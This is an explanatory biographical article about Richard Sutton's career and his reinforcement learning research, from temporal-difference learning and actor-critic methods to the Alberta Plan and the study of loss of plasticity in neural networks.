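# Richard Sutton: his career and his work on reinforcement learning

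## How did a psychology student come to study learning from reward?

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who founded modern reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, his doctoral supervisor. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Sutton was born in Toledo, Ohio, around 1957. He became a professor at the University of Alberta in 2003, shared the 2024 Turing Award with Barto, and co-founded the AI company Oak Lab in July 2026.

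A driver who has just moved to a city and commutes to work each morning can illustrate the field's basic terms. The driver is the agent, a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives reward. The reward is a single number at the end of each trip, and it is higher when the driver arrives sooner. The driver's policy is a rule for which way to turn at each junction. After a few weeks, the driver also has a rough sense of how well the trip will go from any given junction. This is a value function, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from each situation. Nobody tells the driver which turns are right. If a local passenger named the correct turn every time and the driver learned to copy, that would be supervised learning, which is learning from examples that come with the right answer.

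The driver's way of learning is hard because a trip with thirty turns yields only one number. After a bad trip, the driver has to work out which turn was to blame. This problem is called credit assignment, and it became the subject of Sutton's doctoral thesis.

### From Stanford to Amherst

Sutton first used computers in high school. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he was fascinated that they could do only what they were told, and he wondered whether a machine could have a mind. Few universities offered a computer science degree when he started at Stanford in the 1970s, so he enrolled in psychology and took computing courses on the side. Psychology soon frustrated him. *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), a profile by Amii, the Alberta institute he advises, attributes this to what he felt was rigid thinking and resistance to new views, even when there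 was good evidence for them.

Sutton did take one idea from psychologists who studied animals, which was that animals "do things to get rewards," as he put it in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*. He was reading whatever the Stanford library had on learning and machine intelligence, and nearly all of it dealt with recognising patterns from examples. He found one author who wrote about machine learning in terms of rewards, A. Harry Klopf, a scientist at the US Air Force's research laboratory. Sutton wrote him a letter, which led to a lunch, and Klopf suggested that he apply to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where the Air Force was paying for a project to test Klopf's ideas. Sutton took his BA in psychology in 1978 and went to Amherst.

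According to UMass Amherst's *Andrew G. Barto*, Barto was already there, having joined in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher with a first degree in mathematics and a doctorate in computer science from Michigan. In Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, an interview with both men, he recalled that for five years he had no teaching and the professors in charge left him and Sutton alone. Barto and Sutton credit Klopf with the founding idea and dedicate the second edition of their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), to his memory, though UMass Amherst's feature *Positive Reinforcement* (2025) presents the idea as Barto's.

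### Klopf's pleasure-seeking neurons

Klopf had published his theory in a 1972 monograph. He proposed that each neuron is a hedonist that works to get as much excitation and as little inhibition as it can, and that the goals of the whole animal arise from the interactions of these cells. Researchers at the time mostly treated a neuron as a simple logic gate and expected purposeful behaviour to appear only when many neurons worked together.

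*Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton's (1981) final report to the Air Force, describes Klopf's proposed rule. If a neuron fires and receives further excitation within a second or so, the excitatory connections that made it fire grow stronger, and it will fire more readily when the same inputs return. If it receives inhibition instead, the inhibitory connections that were active at the time grow stronger, and it becomes less likely to respond. Klopf's new idea was to apply to a single cell a principle that psychologists knew as the law of effect. Edward Thorndike had formulated it for whole animals: an act followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and an act followed by discomfort becomes less likely.

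He also thought that living things aim at a maximum, a condition for which he coined the word heterostasis. He rejected the common view that they aim at homeostasis, the keeping of vital quantities within safe limits. Barto and Sutton noted that, on his view, an animal's direct goal may simply be to have certain sensations as often as possible. Evolution has determined which sensations, since lineages that sought the wrong ones died out, so seeking them usually keeps the animal alive as a side effect.

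The Air Force wanted to know whether any of this was new and worth pursuing, and Barto and Sutton concluded in the report that it was both. They called their simulated units "adaptive elements" and did not claim that real neurons follow the rule, which is still an open question. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a memoir of his forty years in the field, Barto (2019) points to a 2018 experiment in which researchers activated a mouse's dopamine cells, which take part in signalling reward, whenever a chosen group of its neurons produced a target pattern. The pattern became more frequent. Klopf's hypothesis would explain that result, but so would others.

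### An old idea that had gone missing

Part of the job at Amherst was to find out who had tried learning from reward before, and the idea went back to the beginnings of computing. Alan Turing sketched a machine with pleasure and pain signals in a 1948 report. In his 1954 Princeton thesis, Marvin Minsky, who became one of the founders of AI, described a network of analogue hardware that learned from reward. In 1961 he wrote about what he called the credit assignment problem.

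The most successful forerunner was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It played against itself and scored each board position with a formula that added up features of the position. Before each move, it looked some way ahead to find the position that the best play on both sides would lead to, then adjusted the formula to bring the current position's score closer to the later one's. This got around the problem of the thirty turns, because the program could learn from every move without waiting for the end of the game. It eventually played better than Samuel, but never as well as an expert.

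By the late 1970s hardly anyone was following this up, partly because most AI researchers had moved to programs that manipulate symbols and to expert systems, which apply rules supplied by human specialists. They considered trial and error a weak general-purpose method. Barto and Sutton also found that many researchers had stopped studying trial and error without noticing. Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated a reward-driven network in 1954, but their next paper, a year later, was entirely about classifying patterns. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff likened their learning rule to a boss who looks for a better worker "by trial and error", but the rule needed the correct output for every example.

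Barto traces the confusion to the word "error". In supervised learning, an error is the gap between what the system did and what it should have done, so somebody has to know what it should have done. A reward only rates what happened. The driver's arrival time is a good rating even if no one in the city knows the best route. But a rating doesn't show what would have been better, so the learner must try different things. The perceptron, the best-known learning network of the period, needed a teacher with the answers. Barto and Sutton objected that it would still depend on the teacher even if it could draw any boundary between categories, whereas critics usually complained that it could draw only simple ones.

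### Expectation from moment to moment

Sutton's training in psychology first proved useful in work on Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event, such as a bell, predicts another, such as food. Designers of neural networks usually modelled this with Donald Hebb's 1949 rule that the connection between two cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. In *Toward a Modern Theory of Adaptive Networks*, published in *Psychological Review* in 1981 with Sutton as first author, he and Barto argued that animals do not learn this way. In a version included in their report to the Air Force, they sharply criticized network theorists for repeatedly citing conditioning in support of models whose simplest predictions the experiments contradicted.

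The trouble is expectation. Teach a rat that a bell means food, then sound the bell together with a light and give food again. Light and food now occur side by side, so Hebb's rule would link them, but the rat learns very little about the light, since the bell had already told it that food was coming. Psychologists had a good theory of this, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. It holds that an animal learns in proportion to its surprise:

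change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (actual outcome − outcome expected from all cues present)

This is essentially the same formula as Widrow and Hoff's, which engineers had reached independently. But it treats a whole trial as one event and makes one update at the end, so it cannot represent whether the bell came two seconds before the food or half a second after.

Sutton and Barto rebuilt the idea so that it ran continuously. In their model each cue leaves behind a fading trace, which marks its connection as open to change for a short while. The unit's output at any moment combines what the cues predict with whatever is actually arriving. In the simplest version, learning follows the change in that output:

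change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (output now − output a moment ago) × the cue's trace

The bell sounds and leaves a trace. When food arrives, the output jumps and the bell gains strength. After enough repetitions, the bell raises the output and the food produces no further jump, so learning stops, as it should when nothing surprising happens. If a light then comes before the bell and the food is left out, the bell's onset raises the output while the light's trace is still fresh. The light therefore gains strength too, at least for a time, though food has never followed it. Animals learn such chains, but the Rescorla–Wagner formula predicts the opposite because it accounts only for the missing food. NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*, an announcement by the US science agency that funded much of Barto's research, lists explaining behaviour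 that the formula could not among the pair's earliest breakthroughs.

### An actor and a critic

The conditioning model could only predict, but the report also describes a long series of units that could act. Many of them failed, and the report's account of how each fault led to the next design is probably the best record of how Sutton and Barto arrived at their method.

One early unit strengthened its last action if the payoff rose and weakened it if the payoff fell. This rule fails in situations where the payoff falls whatever the unit does, because even the better of two bad actions is weakened every time it is tried, and the unit never settles on it. So they added a second part, a "predictor", which learned how much payoff to expect in each situation. The first part, which they already called the "actor", then learned from the difference between the actual and expected payoff, so an action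 that did better than expected was strengthened even if the payoff fell.

The problem of delay remained. Sometimes the only way to a high payoff is through a series of low ones, and a unit that learns only from the immediate payoff will never take it. Their solution was to use the prediction itself as a reward. If an action leads to a situation where the predicted payoff is higher, the increase acts as an immediate reward, whatever the payoff at that instant. The report's section on these designs ends with a unit in which both parts learn from the same quantity, the current payoff plus the change in predicted payoff. In 1981 this was a proposal, and the two wrote that they were still investigating it.

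The test came two years later, when Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) simulated a standard control problem in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*. Charles Anderson was Barto's second doctoral student. In the problem, a pole is hinged to a cart on a short track, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart one way or the other. The learning system had no description of the physics and no examples of good pushes. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole tipped past a set angle or the cart hit the end of the track, and by then the controller might have made thousands of pushes.

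They compared their system with BOXES, a program that Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had published in 1968. BOXES divided the possible states of the cart and pole into regions called boxes and kept a preferred push for each. After a failure, it penalised the boxes that the cart and pole had passed through, the most recent ones most heavily. This is a sensible but crude way to assign credit, because the last few pushes before a fall may have been right but too late to help, while the real mistake came earlier.

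The 1983 system had two units. The actor (called the "associative search element" in the paper) chose the pushes. The critic (the "adaptive critic element") learned to predict from the present state how close failure was. The actor received credit when a push took the cart to a state the critic rated as safer, and blame when the new state was rated as more dangerous, without waiting for the pole to fall. The critic used the same changes in rating to correct its earlier predictions, so over many attempts, predictions of failure spread back to the states from which falls tended to begin. In the terms of the driving example, the actor holds the policy and the critic holds the value function.

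The pair kept the pole up for more than 60,000 time steps before the end of its hundredth attempt. BOXES had needed about 600 attempts to reach 72,000 steps. The pair needed roughly a sixth as many attempts because it learned more from each failure, though the comparison is inexact because the two runs reached different lengths. Barto and colleagues also argued that a unit inside a large network faces a learning problem at least as hard as this one, so anyone who hopes to build such networks should want units that can handle it.

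Success with one simulated pole was limited evidence that the method was general. In 1985, Oliver Selfridge, an AI pioneer who had advised the Amherst project, worked with Sutton and Barto on variants of the task. In some of them, the learner had to avoid particular pole positions, again without being told how. In *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (1992), Jervis and Fallside got the same controller to improve with practice on a physical pole. As far as they knew, they were the first to do so in real time.

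### The thesis

The pole experiment showed that the combination worked, but not which ingredient mattered or whether older methods would do as well on other problems. Sutton (1984) examined these questions in his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*. He focused on the temporal half of the credit problem, which is how to determine when the behaviour that deserves credit took place. He set aside the other half, which is how a system should arrive at a good description of its situation.

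The thesis is mostly a long series of computational experiments comparing learning rules. Sutton tested several of his own against older ones from Samuel, from Michie and Chambers, and from mathematical learning theory, on tasks that isolated one difficulty at a time and then combined them. The simplest task was a choice between two options rewarded at different rates, and the hardest was balancing the pole. Learning slowed badly when reward was delayed, when nearly everything the agent did was punished or nearly everything was rewarded, and when situations resembled each other in misleading ways. In some cases the older rules got worse with practice.

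Two mechanisms helped most, and both had appeared in the report to the Air Force. The first compared each reward with the reward expected, which deals with the lopsided cases. The second treated a rise in predicted reward as a reward, which deals with delay. Sutton's new rule for learning the predictions also did better than a version of Samuel's method that he had adapted to the same tasks. Barto recalled being surprised that a student had improved on a central part of such a venerable program, especially because he and Sutton had not at first fully seen how close their work was to Samuel's. Sutton devoted a paper to the prediction rule in 1988, calling it temporal-difference learning.

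## What did Sutton work out between his doctorate and his move to Canada?

In 1985 Sutton left Amherst for GTE Laboratories in Waltham, Massachusetts, the research arm of a telephone company, where he spent nine years. He led the lab's project on machine learning with neural networks, according to the biography for his talk *Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality with Reinforcement Learning*. He then returned to UMass until 1998, in a post he described to Communications of the ACM as "unpaid, part-time". From 1998 to 2002 he worked in the AI department of AT&T's Shannon Laboratory in New Jersey.

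### Learning from the next prediction

Sutton's first major result at GTE concerned the prediction rule from his thesis. Until then, researchers had used such rules only as parts of larger systems, like Samuel's checkers program or the critic that helped balance the pole, and nobody understood well why they worked. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) studied the rule on its own, as a way of learning to predict anything, whether or not reward was involved.

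His opening example was a forecaster who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference (TD) learner immediately raises its forecast for days like Monday. A supervised learner has to store Monday's data until Saturday and then adjust its forecast towards the actual outcome.

When the thing to predict is future reward, researchers now write the simplest form of the update like this:

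V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent has just left, and V(s) is its estimate of the total future reward from there. The agent received the reward r on the way to the next situation, s′, for which its estimate is V(s′). The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward, and at 1 they count equally. So r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, made one step later with more information. The part in square brackets, called the TD error, is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The learning rate α (alpha) sets what fraction of that difference to add to the old estimate, and the arrow means the result replaces the old V(s).

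Sutton and Barto illustrate the update in their textbook with a random walk along a row of five positions. Each walk starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability until it runs off one end. Running off the right end brings a reward of 1 and every other step brings 0, so the value of a position is the chance of leaving on the right. From left to right, the true values are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6.

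Suppose the learner starts with a guess of 0.5 everywhere, with α = 0.1 and γ = 1, and the first walk runs off the left end. Steps from one position to another change nothing, because both estimates are 0.5 and there is no reward. The last step leads from the leftmost position to the end, where the value is 0:

0.5 + 0.1 × [0 + 1 × 0 − 0.5] = 0.45

Only the leftmost value changes, and it moves towards its correct value. On later walks it will lower its neighbour's value, which will then lower the next one in, and so on.

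Sutton used a board game example to explain why it can be better to learn from a guess even when the real outcome will be available soon. A player reaches an unfamiliar position, which leads to a familiar one that has lost 90% of the time, but this time the player gets lucky and wins. A learner that uses only outcomes will rate the unfamiliar position as a winning one, while a TD learner will rate it as bad because of the position it led to. The TD learner is probably correct, since the luck came afterwards. Sutton also noted that TD learning would go wrong if the bad position always led to victory when reached from the unfamiliar one, because its general record would then be misleading.

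He tested the idea on the five-position walk. He generated 100 training sets of ten walks each and used them to train seven versions of the method. The versions differed in λ (lambda), a number that sets how far back along a walk each change in prediction affects earlier predictions. At λ = 0 only the most recent prediction changes, as in the formula above. At λ = 1 all the earlier predictions in the walk change equally, and Sutton proved that the total change then equals the one Widrow and Hoff's supervised rule would produce. He could therefore compare TD learning with supervised learning while keeping everything else the same.

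When Sutton presented each set repeatedly until the predictions settled, the error was lowest at λ = 0 and highest for the supervised rule. The axis of the corrected plot in a later *Erratum* runs from 0.19 to 0.25, so TD learning reduced the error by about a quarter at most. When he presented each set only once, the supervised rule again did worst, but the best λ was about 0.3. At λ = 0, information about an outcome moves back only one position per walk, which is a handicap with only ten walks.

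The first of these results was surprising because Widrow and Hoff's rule was known to give the smallest possible error when the training examples are presented repeatedly. But that guarantee covers only those examples. Sutton and Barto explain the difference with eight short sequences. Situation B occurs in all eight, and a reward of 1 follows it in six. Situation A occurs once, leading to B and then to no reward. A method that fits the outcomes gives A a value of 0, which matches the data perfectly. TD learning gives A a value of 3/4, because A led to B, which is worth 3/4. If what happens after B doesn't depend on how the agent got there, 3/4 is the better prediction of future rewards.

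Sutton also proved that the average predictions of TD learning at λ = 0 converge to the correct values on problems like the random walk if the learning rate is small enough. This was the first such proof for any TD method, and others later extended it. In practice, TD learning is usually faster than waiting for outcomes, but no one had proved this in general, and Sutton and Barto still listed it as an open question in 2018.

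Sutton made clear that the basic idea was older. He credited Samuel with the earliest known use of a TD method and saw the same idea in John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which rules in a program pass credit back to the rules that triggered them. In 1977 Ian Witten had proposed correcting predictions of discounted reward with essentially the error in the formula above. Sutton recognised these as cases of one general method, named it, and provided the first solid theory and a clean test.

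### Backgammon and dopamine

Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied TD learning to backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions, far too many for a program to store a separate value for each. In a program he described in 1992, a neural network estimated the chances of winning from any position and learned by playing against itself. The program came to play far better than any earlier one and, by Sutton and Barto's account, eventually better than the best humans. *Dr. Rich Sutton*, a profile by Canada's AI association, CAIAC, calls it the first major application to demonstrate the power of Sutton's methods.

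The program also depended on backpropagation, which Sutton did not invent. It is the standard method for working out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. Sutton had pointed out in 1988 that it could be combined with TD learning, which determines which moment's prediction to change, while backpropagation determines which connections to change. Charles Anderson, who had worked with him on pole balancing, had already used the two methods together on a harder version of that task and on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle.

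The other striking confirmation came from neuroscience. Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys that were learning to expect juice after a signal. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. After training they fired at the signal instead and hardly reacted to the juice, and if the juice failed to come, their activity dropped when it was due. The TD error follows the same pattern. Unexpected juice produces a positive error. Once the monkey has learned what the signal means, the signal raises the predicted reward, so the positive error occurs then, and the juice, now expected, produces almost none. If the juice is missing, the error is negative.

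Other researchers, not Sutton, made this match. Barto told Communications of the ACM that people who already knew about TD learning saw the resemblance when they looked at Schultz's data. In 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published a model based on the resemblance, and Schultz, Dayan and Montague set out the case in *Science* a year later. In the same interview, Sutton named Schultz, Dayan and Martin Hammer, and said that Barto was important in getting the connections right. He called the result "the greatest interaction between engineering and natural science about the brain ever". ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, said more soberly that reinforcement learning algorithms best explain a wide range of findings about dopamine. The match is impressive because the algorithm came before the data, but similar activity does not prove that the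 cells compute this particular formula.

### Practising on a model

An agent that learns only from real events may need many of them. Around 1990, while still at GTE, Sutton designed Dyna, in which the agent also learns a model of its surroundings and practises on it between real steps. After each real step, the agent updates its value estimates and records in the model what its action led to. It then picks situations and actions it has tried before, looks up in the model what should follow, and updates its estimates as if this had happened.

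Sutton and Barto demonstrate this with a maze of 47 squares and a reward only at the goal. The agents used Q-learning, a TD method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, which learns a value for each action in each situation. On the first attempt, they all took about 1,700 steps. The agent that did no planning took about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route. An agent that made five practice updates per real step took about five attempts, and one that made 50 took three. Planning helped because the agent could extend the known route backwards through the maze while it was still wandering near the start, whereas without planning each trip to the goal added only one more square.

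The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of planning. Sutton and Barto point out in an exercise that the agent without planning does particularly badly because its rule passes credit back only one step at a time, and that a multi-step rule would do better. The experiment also measures attempts in the maze rather than computation, and the agent with 50 practice updates did far more computing per step. The extra computing is worthwhile if real experience is slow or expensive.

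A wrong model can also keep the agent from finding a better route. In another of their mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, but the ordinary Dyna agent never found it. Its model didn't include the shortcut, so more planning only made the agent less likely to look for one. An agent with a bonus for exploration found it.

Sutton presented planning as the old idea of trying things out in one's head, which the psychologist Kenneth Craik had put forward in 1943. He and Barto had published a network with an internal model in 1981, and Long-Ji Lin at Carnegie Mellon soon developed a related method in which agents replayed stored experiences. Dyna was distinctive because it used one learning rule for both real and simulated experience, in steps small enough for the agent to stop planning and act at any time. Researchers debated for much of the 1990s whether agents should use models. Sutton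 told Communications of the ACM that by the end of the decade, the answer was to run both kinds of learning, with and without a model, at once.

### Options

Dyna in this form still plans one small step at a time, which is impractical for long tasks. Someone planning to drive to another city thinks about reaching the motorway, not about each turn of the wheel. Sutton worked on this problem with Doina Precup, his doctoral student at UMass, and Satinder Singh, who was a colleague at AT&T by the time they published their solution in 1999.

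They called it an option, a course of action lasting many steps that an agent can choose and plan with as one unit. An option has three parts: the situations where the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when to stop. For the driver, "get to the motorway" might be an option that can start anywhere in the city. Its policy would give the turn to take at each junction, and its rule would be to stop at the slip road. To plan with this option, the driver needs to know only how long it usually takes, what it costs and where it ends.

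The mathematics for planning with single actions carries over to options almost unchanged, so an agent can mix the two. In the paper's main example, a grid of four rooms joined by doorways, options for walking to a doorway let the agent plan room by room instead of square by square. An agent can also use the individual steps within an option, which lets it abandon one partway if something better comes up and learn about several options from the same experience.

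Others had already built larger actions out of smaller ones. Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson did this for a robot planner in 1972, and operations researchers had long studied decisions whose effects last for varying lengths of time. In the late 1990s Ronald Parr and Stuart Russell, and separately Thomas Dietterich, developed rival schemes for reinforcement learning. Sutton, Precup and Singh contributed a simple definition of such actions that fitted the field's existing methods. But their framework mostly took the options as given and left open how an agent should discover useful ones, a problem Sutton returned to in his later OaK design.

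### Improving the policy directly

In most of the methods so far, the agent learns values and then picks the action with the highest one. This becomes unreliable when a neural network only approximates the values, because a tiny change in a value can switch the agent to a different action. Sutton, David McAllester, Singh and Yishay Mansour, all at AT&T, wrote in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999) that this standard approach had so far proved theoretically intractable. In their alternative, the policy has its own adjustable parameters and gives each action a probability, and learning changes the parameters in whatever direction increases reward.

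The difficulty is that a change of policy affects not only what the agent does in each situation but also which situations it gets into. The agent can't calculate this second effect without knowing how its surroundings work. The policy-gradient theorem shows that it doesn't have to:

∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s, θ) Q(s, a)

The parameters are θ (theta), and J(θ) is the long-run reward that the policy earns. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change with respect to each parameter. The probability of taking action a in situation s is π(a|s, θ), and Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking it. The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent is in situation s under its present policy, and the two Σ signs add over all situations and actions. The formula means that the agent should make good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, giving most weight to the situations it meets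 most. It has no term for how d(s) would change, so the agent can estimate the sum from its own experience.

Ronald Williams had already devised REINFORCE, a method that follows this gradient. It waits until the end of an episode and uses the reward that followed an action in place of Q(s, a). This is correct on average, but a lucky ending can make a bad action look good, so learning tends to be slow. The main new result, as Sutton and colleagues described it, was that the agent can instead use a learned approximation of Q(s, a). The approximation has to have a form that suits the policy, or the agent may adjust the policy in the wrong direction. The result gave the actor and critic of 1983 a firmer theoretical basis. The four also proved for the first time that a method of this general kind converges to a policy that no small adjustment can improve, even when a neural network represents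 the policy.

The formula was not entirely new. The AT&T group acknowledged that Peter Marbach and John Tsitsiklis had given a version for average reward in 1998, and Tsitsiklis and Vijay Konda presented closely related results on actors and critics at the same 1999 conference. Around the same time, Baxter and Bartlett's *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* presented a method similar to REINFORCE for agents that can observe only part of their situation. Of Sutton's main ideas from these years, the formula is probably the one others were closest to reaching without him.

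### The textbook

Sutton and Barto wrote the first edition of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, published in 1998, during Sutton's second period at UMass. The book brought together research from fields that had developed largely apart. Psychologists and some AI researchers had studied trial and error. Control engineers had used value functions since the 1950s, when Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a way of computing the best policy from a complete description of the problem. Sutton and Barto present TD learning as the link between these fields because it bases estimates on other estimates, as dynamic programming does, but learns from raw experience. They credit Watkins and Paul Werbos, among others, with influencing this view.

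Dimitri Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had covered much of the same ground two years earlier in a more mathematical book. Sutton and Barto deliberately avoided a rigorous formal treatment and wrote for readers from all the related disciplines. CAIAC reports that hundreds of courses have used their book. According to ACM, it is still the standard reference, has been cited more than 75,000 times, and enabled thousands of researchers to enter the field. The field was already growing before the book appeared. By CAIAC's count, references to reinforcement learning rose from a few dozen a year in the 1980s to about 1,000 papers a year by 1997.

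The second edition, published in 2018, is about twice as long as the first. It adds chapters on psychology and neuroscience, a fuller treatment of learning about one policy while following another, and a section on policy gradients, which had barely begun to develop when the first came out.

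## What has he built and pursued since moving to Alberta in 2003?

Sutton joined the University of Alberta's computing science department in August 2003, when jobs and funding in AI were scarce. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia, he later said he moved because the university offered him a tenured professorship and was hiring other impressive people, and because he disliked American politics after the invasion of Iraq. He had a melanoma that had spread to his brain, which made hiring him something of a gamble, as Jonathan Schaeffer, the dean of science, said in a University of Alberta profile. Doctors last saw his tumours in 2004.

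The university asked him to launch a $6.75-million AI programme. He founded the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence lab to look for methods that would overcome the field's limitations and come closer to human abilities, and he became chief scientific advisor of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). His best-known doctoral student there, David Silver, went on to lead the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI company. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, victories that ACM calls the most prominent example of reinforcement learning. Silver has since announced his own company, which is betting on a similar approach, according to Zhong's Chinese-language article *Nearly 70, Sutton Founds Oak Lab* (2026).

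In July 2017 DeepMind opened its first research lab outside London, in Edmonton. Sutton founded it with two Alberta colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. Schaeffer thought DeepMind would probably not have come without Sutton. Alphabet closed the office in 2023 as part of wider cutbacks.

Most of Sutton's honours date from his years in Alberta. The Royal Society of Canada elected him a fellow in 2016, and the Royal Society in London in 2021. On 5 March 2025, ACM named him and Barto as winners of the 2024 Turing Award "for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning". Google funds the award's $1 million prize. The two men also share the Frank Rosenblatt Award from IEEE, the engineers' association. It appears to be the 2026 award, but The Canadian Encyclopedia dates it to 2025, probably because IEEE names its winners the year before.

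### The Alberta Plan

A year before the DeepMind office closed, its three founders set out a research programme for the next five to ten years in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022). They wanted to build an agent that starts out simple and becomes complex only because it spends a long time in a complex world. It would learn from its own observations, actions and rewards, without special training sets or help from people.

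Their most distinctive requirement was what they called temporal uniformity: the agent treats every moment alike. It has no training phase, and if it learns or plans at all, it does so on every time step. The three described this partly as a discipline they imposed on themselves, because it leaves fewer designs to consider. They acknowledged that it went against current practice, in which developers usually train a system on prepared data and then stop training it.

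The basic agent has four parts. One summarises past experience into a description of the present situation, another holds the policies, a third holds the value functions, and the last is a model that predicts what an action or option will lead to. Because the agent has to act quickly, it plans in the background whenever it has time. It can choose a safe action for now and put off a risky decision until it has planned further.

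The first of the plan's twelve steps is supervised learning, without reward, on an endless stream of examples in which the right answers slowly drift. Sutton and his co-authors began there because they wanted to meet each difficulty in the simplest setting where it occurs. The learner adjusts the weight it gives to each input by Widrow and Hoff's rule, but each input has its own learning rate, which the system must also learn. Suppose the driver wants to predict how long a trip will take. Rain should have a high rate if its effect on traffic keeps changing, while the colour of the car in front should have a rate near zero. Sutton's method for learning these rates, IDBD, which he published in 1992, raises a weight's learning rate when successive corrections to that weight tend to go in the same direction, and lowers the rate when they tend to cancel out.

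In step 2 the learner also has to build new features, or signals, by combining the ones it has. It can keep only a limited number, so it must choose which to discard. Steps 3 to 6 apply these methods to predicting future events and then to choosing actions, including in tasks that never end, where the agent aims for the highest average reward. Steps 7 to 9 add planning, with a prototype similar to Dyna. In step 10 the agent creates its own options, and in step 11, called Oak, it also replaces the ones that prove useless. The last step uses such an agent to help another agent, or a person, make better decisions.

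The three called all research plans "suspect and provisional" and expected the later steps to change a good deal. They said that nobody knew how an agent should learn to summarise its experience, which every other part relies on, and that it was unclear how to plan well with a model that is only approximately right.

Sutton kept pursuing the plan after DeepMind left. In May 2023, he announced a non-profit group to carry it out, as reported in Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023). The group became the Openmind Research Institute. According to The Logic's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research*, it would be an open-source organisation and launch that October. On 25 September, Amii announced that Sutton was also joining John Carmack, a video game programmer and virtual-reality pioneer, to work towards artificial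 general intelligence. He became a research scientist at Carmack's Dallas-based company, Keen Technologies.

### Networks that stop learning

The plan requires a neural network that can keep learning for as long as the agent runs. In 2024 Sutton and five Alberta colleagues published evidence in *Nature* that standard networks gradually lose this ability. Their paper, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024), distinguishes this loss from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks after learning new ones. A network that has lost plasticity gets worse at learning anything new. Psychologists had reported the effect in small networks around 2000, and several groups had recently seen it in modern ones, but nobody had tested it this systematically.

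The main experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers paired its 1,000 categories to make a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 images and tested it on 200 others. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a lasting fall in accuracy would mean the network was learning less well.

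On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 50%. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which only adds up weighted inputs and has no intermediate layers. Accuracy dropped across a wide range of learning rates and other settings, though these affected when the drop began.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old images as well, so forgetting did not cause its later problems. At first, its earlier learning helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 kinds of object the loss of plasticity began to show, and at 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than the fresh network's.

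The effect was worst in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method that developers have also applied to LLMs. Even when the task stayed the same, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, it was failing on every attempt.

Inside the failing networks, many units had become inactive and others had become too similar to each other. A new network has variety because its connections start with small random strengths, and ordinary training gradually uses this variety up. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps putting a little back. It trains the network as usual but also keeps a score for each unit:

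usefulness = running average of (size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing connections)

From time to time the algorithm takes the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming connections. It sets the outgoing connections to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network can already do. That also gives the unit a score of zero, so the algorithm has to exempt it from replacement for a while. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the algorithm replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates, and the loss of plasticity disappeared.

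Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting connections. Their results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, the network kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks with L2 regularization, a common technique that keeps shrinking the connections and adds no randomness. Continual backpropagation did better still. But the network in the second experiment already used L2 regularization and still lost plasticity, and in the walking task the technique made the connections so small that the robot could not settle into good behaviour. Continual backpropagation did better on the walking task, but the researchers reported it only in combination with a little L2 regularization, because without it the results depended heavily on the settings.

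It is also unclear how much the finding applies to LLMs. Dohare and colleagues did not test any, because a systematic study would have needed many training runs costing millions of dollars each. In a cheaper experiment with handwritten digits, the largest networks lost the least plasticity, although they still lost some.

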